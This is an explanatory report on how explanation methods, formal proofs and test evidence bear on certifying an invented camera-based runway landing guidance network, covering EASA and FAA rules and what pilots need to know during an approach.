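### A Shapley example

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. In machine learning, the input features are the players and the model's score is the payoff. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the score when that feature is added, averaged over every order in which the features could be added.

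Take an invented runway detector whose score runs from 0 to 1. A developer edits one photograph so that it shows the runway edges, the approach lights (rows of lamps in front of the runway), both, or neither:

| Visible in the image | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| Runway edges only | 0.5 |
| Approach lights only | 0.7 |
| Both | 0.9 |

If the edges appear first, they raise the score from 0.1 to 0.5, a gain of 0.4. If they appear after the lights, they raise it from 0.7 to 0.9, a gain of 0.2. Their Shapley value is the average of the two gains, 0.3. The lights add 0.6 if they appear first and 0.4 if they appear second, so their Shapley value is 0.5.

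The two values add up to 0.8, the difference between the score with both features and the score with neither. The method guarantees this sum, so it is not evidence that the division reflects how the model works. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that methods with this property trivially pass the test for it.

The result should worry the developer because the landing guidance system is used in daylight, when the lights may be off, and many small airfields have none. The developer would next measure how often the detector finds runways without lights and count how many such runways are in the training data. Because lights without a runway scored 0.7, the developer would also test the detector on rows of lamps along roads and in car parks. Depending on the results, the developer could add images and retrain, or exclude runways without approach lights from the operational design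 domain.

For this work, the table of scores is more useful than the Shapley values. If the score for edges alone were 0.4 and the score for lights alone were 0.6, the Shapley values would still be 0.3 and 0.5. But a detector that reports a runway only when the score is above 0.45 would find an unlit runway with the original scores and miss it with the new ones.

A full table is rarely possible, however, because even 20 features give more than a million combinations. Programs therefore usually estimate Shapley values from a sample. The developer also has to decide what replaces a missing feature. Filling the gap with grey paint or realistic grass may give different scores, and therefore different explanations of the same output.

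None of this helps a pilot on approach. The values divide up a detection score and do not show whether the corners are in the right place. Three of the four scores come from edited pictures that do not match the scene in front of the aircraft, and the pilot can already see whether the lights are on. The pilot could use the result of the developer's investigation, such as a line in the manual that forbids using the guidance on runways without approach lights.

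### Counterfactual examples

A counterfactual example shows how the input would have had to differ for the output to change. Mathematically, it is the input x′ closest to the original x for which the output differs by more than a chosen amount. A person can also design one by hand, such as the picture in which grass replaces the paved strip.

A program can search for counterfactuals automatically, but unless the developers restrict it to realistic changes, it may find a pattern of noise too faint to see. EASA suggests this kind of search for testing robustness. It can show how easily the output changes, but it gives the developers no information about paved strips. A counterfactual also identifies only one change that would have been enough, and others, such as removing a shadow, might have moved the corners too.

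### Confidence estimates and calibration

A confidence estimate shows the user how likely an output is to be right, or how large its error may be. It is calibrated if it matches the results, for example, if answers given 90% confidence are right nine times out of ten. A network's raw score between 0 and 1 may look like a probability without being calibrated.

One way to estimate uncertainty is to train several networks and measure how far their answers differ. Another, called Monte Carlo dropout, runs one network many times with random parts switched off. Both methods detect disagreement, so they can miss a consistent error. If the people who labelled the images mistakenly marked the outer edge of every paved strip, all the networks will probably learn that mistake and agree on it.

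Conformal prediction instead uses measured errors to set a margin around each output. The developers run the finished model on, for example, 999 labelled images that were not used in training, and sort the errors from smallest to largest. If the 990th error is 3 pixels, they put a 3-pixel margin around each new predicted corner. The true corner then lies within the margin at least 99% of the time, however the model works inside, provided new images come from the same mix of conditions as the 999. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) applies the method to several runway detectors, with both fixed margins and margins that grow with the size of the detected box.

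This guarantee holds only on average, and so does calibration. Suppose 1% of images show a paved strip, and the network gets only those images wrong. A system that always displays 99% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it gives no warning at any runway with a strip. Developers therefore have to check calibration separately for each condition, and they can do so only for conditions they thought of and recorded.

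### Do the explanations match the model?

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model used. Researchers usually test this by changing the model or the input. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) summarises two influential older tests. Adebayo and colleagues showed that saliency methods can be insensitive to the model's parameters, whereas a faithful explanation should depend on them. Hooker and colleagues removed the pixels that each method ranked highest, retrained the models, and found that several methods did little better than a random ranking.

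Poolpol and colleagues then tested seven methods on a network that classifies breast scans. They kept 116 of the 1,022 scans for testing. They removed parts of each scan in steps of 5%, starting with the parts that a method ranked as most important, and recorded the network's confidence. A faithful ranking should make the confidence fall quickly, so a lower average is better. Random removal gave an average of 0.512, and the two best methods both gave 0.336.

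These figures come from a procedure that made the network ignore the removed parts completely. When the researchers painted those parts black instead, the difference between random removal and the methods they compared almost disappeared: random removal scored 0.355 and the methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358. This is probably because black patches are unlike anything in the training data and confuse the network wherever they are. Developers who choose the wrong way of removing pixels could therefore reject a good method or accept a poor one. The network classified only 57% of the test scans correctly, and Poolpol and colleagues do not know whether their ranking of the methods holds for better models.

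Sharper maps are not necessarily more faithful. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* compares two methods on 200 images. One highlighted the fingers tightly, and the other highlighted the whole hand and some of its surroundings. When the network received only the region highlighted in the sharper map, its confidence fell by 97.4% on average, because it had been using the rest of the hand. Some of this fall may have occurred because the masked images looked unnatural, as in the test with black patches.

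*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) examines SHAP, a widely used method for estimating Shapley values. The researchers changed each of 116 features inside a trained model and compared the effects with SHAP's values. In one set-up, the correlation (where 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.256 for the size of the effects and close to zero for their direction. The values gave a rough idea of which features mattered but almost no indication of whether a feature raised or lowered the output.

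None of these three tests used runway images, and the best methods in the scan study clearly beat random removal. Attribution is still useful for deciding what to test next, since a developer who follows a false lead loses some time but endangers nobody. To conclude what caused an error, the developer needs a direct test, such as painting the lights out of the image.

### Looking inside the network

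Valentin and colleagues trained a network to find runway corners in images from two simulators and two satellite sources. They then looked for unwanted cues in the network's internal values, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. The network divides each image into 256 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. The researchers broke these descriptions down into 512 recurring patterns, only a few of which are active in any one patch.

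They classed a pattern as content if it behaved the same way across all four image sources, and otherwise as style. Content patterns tended to follow the structure of the runway, while style patterns followed appearance, such as colour or haze. The last stage of the network, which calculates the corners, placed almost all of its weight on content patterns. They also used 34 of the patterns to recognise images in which the network had not found enough of the runway. Given one such image and one suitable image, this check ranked them correctly 96% of the time, though the dataset was artificially constructed.

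This check is more relevant to the landing guidance system than the tests on scans and hands, and it partly answers the question that test results leave open. But it counts a pattern as content if all four sources share it, even if the pattern isn't part of the runway. Paved strips appear in satellite pictures and may appear in simulators too, so a network that mistakes them for runway could pass. Valentin and colleagues present the check as a necessary condition and think that fully explaining how a deep network works is out of reach for now.

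### What a proof adds: ACAS Xu

Formal verification proves that a model's output satisfies a stated property for every input within a stated range, without explaining why the model produces that output. The best-known aviation example is an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers compressed a table of about two gigabytes, which gave the best advice for each situation, into 45 small neural networks. Each network receives five numbers: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible pieces of advice, which are a weak or strong turn to the left or right, and "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed.

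In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked ten properties of these networks. One concerns an aircraft that is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying towards the drone, when the drone's speed is at least 980 feet per second and the other aircraft's is at least 960. The researchers proved for 42 of the networks that "clear of conflict" is never the preferred advice in this range.

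The proof is possible because each of a network's 300 internal units either passes its input on unchanged, if the input is positive, or outputs zero. For any given combination of these behaviours, the network reduces to linear equations, and a program can determine exactly whether any input violates the property. There are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, too many to try one by one, but the program rules out large groups of them at once. It found inputs that violated some other properties.

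Testing could not establish this result, because the range contains infinitely many inputs. But the proof does not explain why a network recommends a particular turn, and it does not cover an aircraft at 2,000 feet. It rules out an absurd answer, but it does not show that the drone escapes, because at these speeds the two aircraft are less than a second from meeting and even good advice may come too late.

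In *Neural network compression of ACAS Xu early prototype is unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) studied whole encounters. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate obedience to the advice and an intruder that flies straight, and still found situations that ended in a collision, which proofs about single outputs had not ruled out.

An engineer can describe an aircraft straight ahead with five ranges of numbers, but no such ranges define an image of a runway with a paved strip. Developers can instead start from one photograph and try to prove that no small change in its pixels moves the network's estimate of a corner by more than, say, two pixels. EASA considers formal methods promising for robustness but notes that they appear limited to such local evaluations. For the photograph with the paved strip, where the network puts the corner on the wrong edge, a successful proof would show only that the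 estimate stays near that edge when the pixels change slightly.

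## What certifying authorities need to see

Developers decide which tests, proofs and explanations of a model to produce, and the authority has to judge whether they are enough. The authority did not collect the images or train the model, and it may never speak to the people who did. Suppose a specialist company trains the runway network, an avionics supplier builds it into a display, and an aircraft manufacturer applies for approval. If the authority asks how the labellers treated paved strips, the question has to go through the manufacturer and the supplier, under two commercial contracts, before it reaches anyone who knows the answer, and the specialist may consider that answer a trade secret.

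The applicant often has more machine learning experts than the authority. EASA advises aviation authorities to form an internal group that covers safety, operations, certification, data, cybersecurity, law and human factors. It also recommends holding informal technical discussions early and asking applicants to describe the system's function, limits, data and tests before discussing the detailed route to approval. Early discussion matters because an applicant that has spent two years collecting images will resist a request for different ones.

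The authority should settle its access at the same stage. If it discovers during the final review that a supplier's contract bars it from seeing the training data, it will have to delay the aircraft or accept a summary instead.

### Six kinds of evidence

The authority needs six kinds of information about the landing guidance system, and each has its own obstacle:

| Evidence | Question for the applicant | What gets in the way |
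|---|---|---|
| Intended function | Does the system only inform the pilot, or does it also advise aborting a landing? | A modest description can reduce the evidence the applicant owes |
| Operating limits | Do the approved conditions include runways with paved strips? | Nobody can list every feature of a scene that affects the network |
| Data provenance | Where do the images come from, and what rules did the labellers follow? | A supplier may hold the records, and there are too many images to review |
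| Test evidence | How large are the errors at each kind of runway? | The applicant chose the test images |
| Known failures | Which images defeated the network, and what did the team do about them? | A frank list can delay approval, and teams discard records of failed versions |
| Change history | Which version did each test use, and what has changed since? | Retraining can alter every parameter, so comparing two versions does not show what changed in their behaviour |

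Because their time is limited, authorities usually review samples, but this works badly for rare conditions. Suppose a reviewer checks 300 training images chosen at random and finds every label correct. The reviewer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong. But if one image in a thousand shows a paved strip, the sample has only a 26% chance of containing at least one. The reviewer would learn more by asking for every image with a strip, provided the developers recorded that feature and the reviewer thought to ask.

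Developers may also use AI tools to prepare the evidence, for example to label runway corners. EASA's conference paper suggests that the authority may not need to examine such a tool if people independently check all its output, but that the applicant should qualify the tool if a safety-related activity relies on unchecked output. Qualifying a tool means showing that it is reliable enough for the risk involved.

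An authority could collect some of its own test images to depend less on the applicant's selection. A few flights to airfields the developers have never used would provide images that nobody could have tuned the model to. There would be too few images to measure how often a rare error occurs, but enough to reveal whether the network works only at familiar airports.

Certifying authorities need records of a model's change history as well as the final program. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, reports that EASA expects applicants to be able to trace each version of a model from the raw data through the training runs to the delivered product. An applicant that changes the onboard computer must analyse which parts of the assurance work to repeat, because the earlier approval does not carry over automatically. For systems already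 in service, *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), a review from the University of the Witwatersrand, concludes that practical guidance remains vague or leaves the process to developers and operators.

### The European rules

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act entered into force in August 2024. Its requirements for high-risk systems, in Chapter III, Section 2, cover risk management, data, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

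The Act applies these requirements to makers of aircraft equipment indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation law, Regulation 2018/1139. The amendment requires the European Commission to take the requirements of Chapter III, Section 2 into account when it adopts detailed rules on airworthiness, air traffic management and unmanned aircraft for AI systems that are safety components. According to the Act's preamble, the legislators chose this route because such sectors already have their own approval procedures and authorities, and the Act was not meant to interfere with them. A separate AI approval could also have contradicted the aviation authority's decision about the same equipment.

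"Take into account" is a weaker instruction than "apply", and it binds the Commission rather than manufacturers. The effect of Article 108 on transparency therefore depends on how the aviation rules adapt Article 13 of the Act, which requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for its deployer to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The deployer is whoever uses the system under their own authority, which would normally be the airline in commercial aviation. The instructions for use must describe the system's purpose, accuracy, limits and foreseeable risks and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that explains its output. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a November 2025 presentation by Waller, also connects Article 13 with instructions for use that contain information about risks.

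The authority instead gets its information from the technical documentation that Article 11 requires. Neither article obliges a developer to explain to the authority why a network gives one output rather than another.

On 10 November 2025, EASA took the first step towards aviation rules for AI with NPA 2025-07, a Notice of Proposed Amendment (a draft on which the public can comment). It contains general specifications for trustworthy AI, and a second proposal is to connect them to the existing rules for each area of aviation. The terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list 17 regulations or sets of rules that EASA intends to amend. These include the rules for maintenance, airline operations and pilot licensing, so the work goes well beyond the three areas in Article 108.

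Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the training press, reports what EASA and others in the industry expect from the first proposal. An organisation would have to assess the risks before requesting authorisation to use AI, and authorities would ask for proof that the training data were suitable. Organisations would also define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations from them, and keep traceable records for oversight and investigations. EASA told Halldale that explainability should help the people who work with a system understand its limitations and intervene safely. Like Article 13, this aims at proper use of the system, but it adds the need to intervene in time. The terms of reference base the rules on EASA's 2024 guidance, so its nine development explainability objectives are probably the best indication of what a developer would have to provide.

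These rules are not yet final. In September 2026, AVweb reported that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA's rulemaking system listed the proposal as awaiting responses to comments. The second proposal was still to come. For now, an applicant seeking approval for the landing guidance system has to agree the requirements with EASA individually.

The law behind the proposal has also changed. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), published nine days after the NPA, proposed amendments to both the AI Act and Regulation 2018/1139. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reported that the high-risk duties would now apply from December 2027 and August 2028. These dates do not set an aircraft manufacturer's compliance deadline, since its duties will come from the aviation rules.

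On 3 June 2026, EASA published Proposed Issue 3 of its Concept Paper, guidance it has revised since 2021, and accepted comments until 12 August. The new issue covers more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions. It also adds Level 3 operations, where there may be nobody present to catch an error with the help of an explanation, so the authority would have to rely more on the evidence it reviews beforehand. Issue 3 is not binding, but it will inform later rulemaking and is the last Concept Paper in EASA's current plan.

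### The FAA roadmap and the joint industry standard

EASA wrote general guidance before approving its first applications, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace. They say the FAA prefers to learn from individual projects before writing broader standards.

The FAA set out this approach in its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance. It wants applicants to use existing safety processes where they are adequate and to start with narrow functions of low criticality. Early approvals are to cover only "learned" models, which stay fixed after training, and not "learning" models, which keep changing in service. The FAA also warns against describing AI as if it were a person, because the designers and developers must remain accountable. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that applicants will have to show that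 the system's decisions are traceable to requirements and that people can understand or oversee them. The "or" matters because a pilot can oversee the landing guidance by looking out of the window without understanding the network.

The roadmap is a strategy that creates no requirements, and the FAA intends to revise it with experience. Where existing methods are not enough, the FAA and the applicant agree on alternatives in an issue paper, which records how one project will satisfy the rules.

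Both authorities expect to draw on a standard that manufacturers, authorities and universities have been writing together since 2019. SAE International calls it ARP6983, and its European partner EUROCAE calls it ED-324. It is meant to fill the gap that conventional software standards leave for trained models. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on a draft, limits the first edition to supervised learning with fixed models. Engineers still have to assess the severity of failures first, and they cannot use this edition if the result calls for assurance level A or B, the levels above C.

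The draft takes what the committee calls a performance-based approach. Once a model is installed on the aircraft, the draft treats it as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. Because a network is wrong on some fraction of images, this makes sense only if the requirement includes an acceptable error rate, so that a "correct" model may still occasionally misplace the corners of a runway.

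The first edition of the standard does not cover human factors, so a supplier could follow all of it and still produce a display that pilots misunderstand. EUROCAE is preparing a separate report on human factors.

The standard was still unfinished in autumn 2026. The committee had received about 1,800 comments in its first ballot and planned to publish in June 2026. The responsible group's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. *Key takeaways from FLY AI 2026 event at Innovation Hub of Eurocontrol* (Corry, 2026) still counted it among "emerging standards" in mid-November. The accompanying use cases are due in June 2027, so even if the standard appears on time, the first applicants will have to apply it without them.

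### The exclusion of levels A and B

EASA still appears to refuse trained components at levels A and B. It told Halldale that its proposed rules deliberately limit how critical an AI system may be at first. EASA did not name a level, but the draft joint standard also stops at level C. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect EASA to revisit the limit as assurance techniques improve.

They add that an applicant cannot lower a model's assurance level just because the model is a small part of a larger system. If an aircraft function requires level B and the runway network contributes to it, the applicant cannot call the network a minor component and develop it to level D. This still seems to allow the applicant to argue that a separate conventional function detects the network's errors and takes over responsibility for safety, but the applicant would have to show that this function is independent of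 the network.

The limit still allows many useful applications, including advice on routes or altitudes and some equipment for small aircraft. But it rules out relying on a network alone to land an airliner, because its errors could be catastrophic.

### The first certification projects

Dubois wrote in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that the first AI systems to appear within a year might be runway overrun alerting, which warns the crew that the aircraft may not stop before the end of the runway, and traffic detection, which looks for other aircraft nearby. Bezzecchi and colleagues reported that the first formal approvals were expected by the end of 2025. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, thought a traffic detection system might follow early in 2026.

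EASA did approve an overrun alerting system in 2026, but probably not the kind that Dubois had in mind. Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Le système ROAAS d'Embraer certifié pour la famille E-Jet E2 en Europe* (2026) describes a system for Embraer airliners that keeps recalculating during the final approach whether the remaining runway is long enough, based on the aircraft's speed, weight, flap setting and braking capability and the condition of the runway. The article does not mention AI, and conventional software can do these calculations, so the approval is not evidence that EASA has certified a trained model. None of these reports confirms that an AI-based version of either system has been certified.

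Until there are final rules, EASA uses special conditions, which add requirements for features that existing rules do not cover, and certification review items, which record how it resolves a particular issue with an applicant. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that EASA bases both on the objectives in its Concept Paper. For traffic detection, Soudain also mentioned continuous safety assessment in service, which suggests that tests before approval would not be enough alone.

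An American project gives a clearer picture. Collins Aerospace developed a function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It replaced a calculation that needed a lot of computing power with a small neural network. Collins chose this function as a trial because the pilot can ignore a poor recommendation and the function needs only level D. The company gave the FAA a paper with three parts:

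- the design of the network, its intended use and the conditions in which it should operate
- the training data, how the company collected and prepared them, and the training procedure
- test results for accuracy, reliability and compliance with the function's requirements

The FAA and Collins then agreed on a method of compliance and recorded it in an approved issue paper. The agreement establishes how to judge the network but does not approve a product that contains it. This account comes partly from the applicant, since Cofer works for Collins.

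As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe them, none of the three parts explains how the network reaches a particular recommendation. But engineers can check the altitude function by running the original calculation on as many cases as they like and comparing the results. The runway network has no original calculation to compare against, so engineers have to rely on a person's judgement of where the corners are, even in a photograph of a runway in haze. The Collins project therefore shows that the FAA will consider a network without an explanation of its reasoning, but it is a weak precedent for camera-based guidance.

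### Does approval require an explanation of the model?

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, thinks that it should. It told Halldale that "black box" systems, whose processing and decisions people cannot understand or track, are unsuitable for aircraft, air traffic control and maintenance. The case for this position can be set out in four premises:

1. An authority should approve a system only if it has good reason to expect acceptable safety in all approved conditions, including those that nobody tested.
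2. Tests alone cannot provide that reason, because they cover only a small sample of the conditions.
3. The rest has to come from knowing why the system works.
4. For a trained model, only an explanation of the model provides this knowledge.

If all four are true, approval requires an explanation.

Few people dispute the first premise. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* similarly argues that high accuracy is not enough, because engineers also have to know how the model performs in rare weather, with incomplete sensor data or after unusual equipment failures.

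The strength of the second premise depends on how rare failures must be. If a system runs for n hours without a dangerous failure, its true failure rate is below about 3/n per hour, with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below 10⁻³ takes 3,000 hours, which is easy. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁵ takes 300,000 hours, which a hundred airliners each flying 3,000 hours a year could collect in one year with the system running in the background. The same fleet would need a hundred years for 10⁻⁷ and ten thousand years for 10⁻⁹. These hours count only if they resemble normal operations and nobody changes the model in the meantime. Even so, the premise is weak at the usual targets for level D, debatable at those for level C and very strong at those for levels A and B.

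Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) defend something close to the third premise in *Explainable AI*. They argue that people can predict a model's behaviour in new conditions only by identifying the mechanisms behind it. Identifying these mechanisms is especially important for rare events, because training data contain few of them and fitting the common cases may make a model less accurate on the rare ones.

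The opposing view is that the authority needs to know that the aircraft will stay safe, not why the model works. The joint committee's presentation describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". An applicant can measure the model's errors, restrict its use to conditions with good results, and design the rest of the system so that the remaining errors do no harm. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* summarises Silva Neto and colleagues' review of 329 publications on AI safety assurance. The review sorts the methods into five groups, only one of which relies on explaining the model. The others are testing the model extensively from outside, restricting outputs to a safe set, falling back on something else after a failure, and checking the system continuously throughout its life. But the review found no framework that unites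 these methods, and most of the research concerned self-driving cars.

This view's weak point is its assumption that the safeguards catch the model's errors. Suppose the runway network gives plausible but wrong guidance on one approach in a thousand, and the runtime monitor catches 99% of these errors. Wrong guidance then reaches the pilot on one approach in 100,000. But if half of the errors come from paved strips, and the monitor catches none of those because the images look familiar, wrong guidance reaches the pilot on about one approach in 2,000, fifty times as often. To choose between the two figures, the authority needs to know something about why the network fails.

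Defenders of the performance view can point out that a better safeguard would catch the error in the earlier example, even if nobody knew why the network selected the edge of the strip. Conventional software could compare the runway width that the system calculates with the published width, find 50 metres instead of 30, and switch off the guidance. But this check would miss an error that shifted both edges of the runway 10 metres to the left, because the width would still be correct. The engineers have to anticipate each type of error or add a source of position that does not depend on the camera.

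The fourth premise is the least convincing. Current explanation techniques can misrepresent a model, and Vinuesa and colleagues themselves warn that these techniques can create a false sense of understanding. Supporters of explanation would do better to ask for tests of particular suspected causes, for example by replacing the paved strip with grass. These tests do not explain the whole network, but they can reveal a fault that average results hide.

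The argument therefore does not justify requiring an explanation for every approved model. At level D, tests and an attentive pilot can be enough. For the landing guidance system, whose errors can contribute to a hazardous failure, the authority has good reason to also ask for evidence about what causes the errors that the monitor misses. EASA takes a similar position. It asks for explainability but, as Bezzecchi and colleagues report, expects additional safety measures when full insight into a model's logic may not be achievable.

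At levels A and B, the tests would take too long and today's explanations are too unreliable to compensate for incomplete testing, so people on both sides of the dispute can support EASA's exclusion. An applicant who needs a function at those levels could still use a network to improve it, as long as conventional equipment keeps the aircraft safe whenever the network is wrong.

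## What pilots need to know, and when

An authority may accept an imperfect model partly because an attentive pilot can catch its errors. To do that, the pilot needs the right information early enough to act on it. EASA's objectives for operational explainability are meant to ensure that pilots get this information in time.

"Operational" covers any activity in which people use an AI system, so EASA counts air traffic controllers, their supervisors and maintenance engineers as end users alongside pilots. This partly explains EASA's inconsistency about mechanics. A mechanic who uses an AI tool to search X-ray images for cracks is an end user of that tool, but one who replaces the landing guidance system's camera is not an end user of the guidance and needs the other kind of explainability.

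### EASA's ten objectives

| Objective | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
| EXP-10 | Determine the need for explanation of each output that matters to the user's task |
| EXP-11 | Present explanations clearly and unambiguously |
| EXP-12 | Make them relevant, so that the user can judge whether a decision or action is appropriate |
| EXP-13 | Set the level of detail to suit the task, the situation, the user's expertise and the user's trust in the system |
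| EXP-14 | Let users adjust the level of detail, if the system can be customised |
| EXP-15 | Define when explanations are available |
| EXP-16 | Let users ask for an explanation or for more detail |
| EXP-17 | Ensure that explanations are valid |
| EXP-18 | Include procedures in the training and instructions for responding to the monitoring of operating limits and confidence |
| EXP-19 | Inform users of unsafe operating conditions in time for them to correct the situation |

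Under relevance, EASA lists six things an explanation might contain: the goal of an action, the assumptions and context of the training, the system's usual way of reasoning, the parts of the situation it took into account, any trade-off (such as between cost and risk), and the sources of its data. For the landing guidance system, the training context and the data source matter most. Its guidance resembles that of a radio landing system, so pilots have to know that the deviations come from a camera, which low sun or haze can affect.

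EASA wants short explanations in urgent situations and allows longer ones when the workload is low. It also expects experienced users to need less detail than novices. It reasons that users who trust the system may accept fewer details, while distrustful users may want more before they accept its decision. But pilots who already trust the guidance are probably the most likely to miss an error, so they particularly need details that could reveal one. EASA itself points out that an explanation that warns of a malfunction will not increase trust, yet such an explanation is one of the most useful a pilot can get.

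EASA gives no method for showing that an explanation is valid. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), which concerns a simulation of British airspace, leaves this to human judgement. In the simulation, AI agents direct the aircraft and can display their plans as the strips that controllers use to keep track of flights. Experts assess the planning from these strips and can recognise a bad plan. But a sensible plan is a valid explanation only if the agent follows it, so someone also has to compare the strips with the instructions the agent later gives.

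The marked picture in the landing guidance system has an advantage here because it shows the corners that the system uses to calculate the deviation. However, smoothing can make the deviation lag behind the corners.

Most of these objectives may not apply to the landing guidance system. EASA places the system at Level 1A and sees no need for special explainability at that level, because it expects such systems to change the pilot's work little. It considers existing rules on cockpit design sufficient and gives the example of CS 25.1302, which requires manufacturers of large aeroplanes to design cockpits that help to prevent crew errors and to manage those that still happen. EASA mentions equivalents for helicopters, gas airships and vertical take-off aircraft, but none for the small aeroplanes that Daedalean had in mind.

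This reasoning covers how pilots use the display but not how the system fails. A radio receiver can also give wrong guidance, but not by mistaking a paved strip for part of the runway, so experience with radio guidance does not prepare a pilot for that error. If EASA counted the signal to abort a landing as help with a decision, the system would move to Level 1B, and the applicant would have to meet EASA's explainability objectives.

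NPA 2025-07, the draft specifications of November 2025, moves operational explainability a step from guidance towards regulation. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2026), the proposal prepares requirements for AI assistance and human-AI teaming and includes guidance on human factors. Waller's slides, also from November 2025, show EASA moving over-reliance from its ethics guidance to its human factors guidance. This change is sensible because designers can test whether pilots follow the AI when it is wrong, and alter the display if they do.

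### Before, during and after the flight

Pilots can draw on their training when there is no time to read. They use what they know about the system to work out for themselves why it behaves as it does, which EASA calls "latent explainability". For the landing guidance system, they need to know roughly how it finds a runway, which scenes cause it to make errors, and which errors the monitor cannot detect. They should also practise with wrong guidance that the system marks as valid, because if every failure in training comes with a warning, pilots may learn to assume that guidance without a warning is right.

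**Before the flight**, pilots need information specific to that flight. A pilot who has learned that paved strips cause errors needs to find out whether the destination has one. Pilots should also read about any new software version, or about settings the airline has changed to suit its own operations, which EASA suggests telling crews about in advance.

During **normal operation**, the pilot needs the current output and any sign that it may be wrong. If a system can act on its own, EASA also wants the crew to receive information before an action that affects the conduct of the flight. For instance, the crew should know before a system lowers the landing gear, because this changes the aircraft's performance and could startle them if they didn't expect it. The landing guidance system only displays information, so its designers mainly have to decide what stays on the screen.

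At an **alert**, the pilot needs to know what has stopped working and what to do. Suppose the monitor switches the guidance off at 400 feet, about 65 seconds before the aircraft reaches the ground. The deviations should disappear at once, because the pilot could mistake a frozen value for a steady approach. A short message that the guidance is unavailable is enough, provided the pilot has practised continuing by eye. The pilot's response is the same whether low sun or an unfamiliar runway surface triggered the monitor.

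The cause of a shutdown becomes useful to the pilot afterwards. EASA accepts that a real-time explanation may have no benefit when time is critical, and lets applicants provide it later or on request. A pilot who learns that low sun caused the shutdown can expect another on the next evening approach from that direction. Without this information, the pilot may conclude that the system is unreliable even though it worked as designed.

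### An approach, second by second

An aircraft approaches the runway from the earlier example, which is 30 metres wide with a 20-metre paved strip on its left. The guidance is 10 metres too far left, but its uncertainty is low and the monitor has found no problem. The aircraft flies at 70 knots on a three-degree glide path in still air, and the pilot follows the guidance exactly.

From directly above the extended centreline, the painted line on the runway appears to point straight up the windscreen. From one side it leans, by an angle that depends on the aircraft's height:

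lean = arctan(sideways offset ÷ height)

| Height | Time to the ground | Distance to go | Lean of the centreline with a 10-metre offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 feet | 160 seconds | 5.8 km | 2° |
| 500 feet | 80 seconds | 2.9 km | 4° |
| 200 feet | 32 seconds | 1.2 km | 9° |
| 100 feet | 16 seconds | 0.6 km | 18° |
| 50 feet | 8 seconds | 0.3 km | 33° |

At **160 seconds**, the display is in descent mode and shows the deviations, their uncertainties and the marked picture. Each output also has a flag showing whether it is valid. The pilot can compare the compass heading with the chart to detect a wrongly selected runway, if that runway has a different direction. This check would not reveal the sideways error, because a parallel shift leaves the heading unchanged.

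The display leaves out the training images, the monitor's thresholds and whatever in the image led the network to these corners, none of which the pilot could use at this point. EASA and Daedalean also do not list the calculated runway width among the displayed items, which is harder to defend. A pilot who saw "50 m" at a 30-metre runway would have a reason to distrust the guidance while there was still plenty of time to respond.

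At **80 seconds**, the deviations are at zero and the approach looks good. Many runways have lights beside them that show whether an aircraft is too high or too low, but these check only the vertical guidance. The stated uncertainty comes from the same camera and network as the error, so it is not an independent check. The best clue is that the strip fills two-fifths of the marked width in the picture at any distance, although the camera may not yet show it clearly enough to tell strip from runway.

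With 32 seconds left, the centreline leans by 9 degrees, and a pilot who is looking outside has a fair chance of noticing. At 16 seconds, the lean is obvious, but a pilot who has kept watching the display has to look up, recognise the error and either correct it or go around. In the last 8 seconds, no text on the display could help.

The evidence a pilot can see outside gets stronger as the aircraft nears the runway, but by the time it is strongest, almost no time is left. Information about paved strips is therefore most valuable before the approach begins. The pilot should have what they need from the display by about 500 feet, and below that height should be looking mainly at the runway.

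### The three-level transparency model

In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed situation-awareness-based agent transparency, a model for deciding what an automatic system should show the person who supervises it. It builds on Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives what is happening, understands what it means and anticipates what will happen next. The model has three levels, which are unrelated to EASA's AI levels.

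| Level of the model | Shown by the landing guidance system | Not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Current state and intent | Selected runway, aircraft position, deviations from the glide path, system health | Little of importance |
| Reasoning | The corners from which the software calculates the deviations | Why the network put the corners there |
| Projected outcome and uncertainty | Uncertainties of the position and deviations | Where the aircraft will touch down, and whether the guidance is likely to last until then |

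Marking the predicted touchdown point would make matters worse at the runway with the paved strip, even though it would fill the gap in the last row. The software would predict a landing on the centreline while the aircraft was heading for the left side of the real runway. A projection contains the errors of the data it is based on, and it may look more convincing than the raw numbers.

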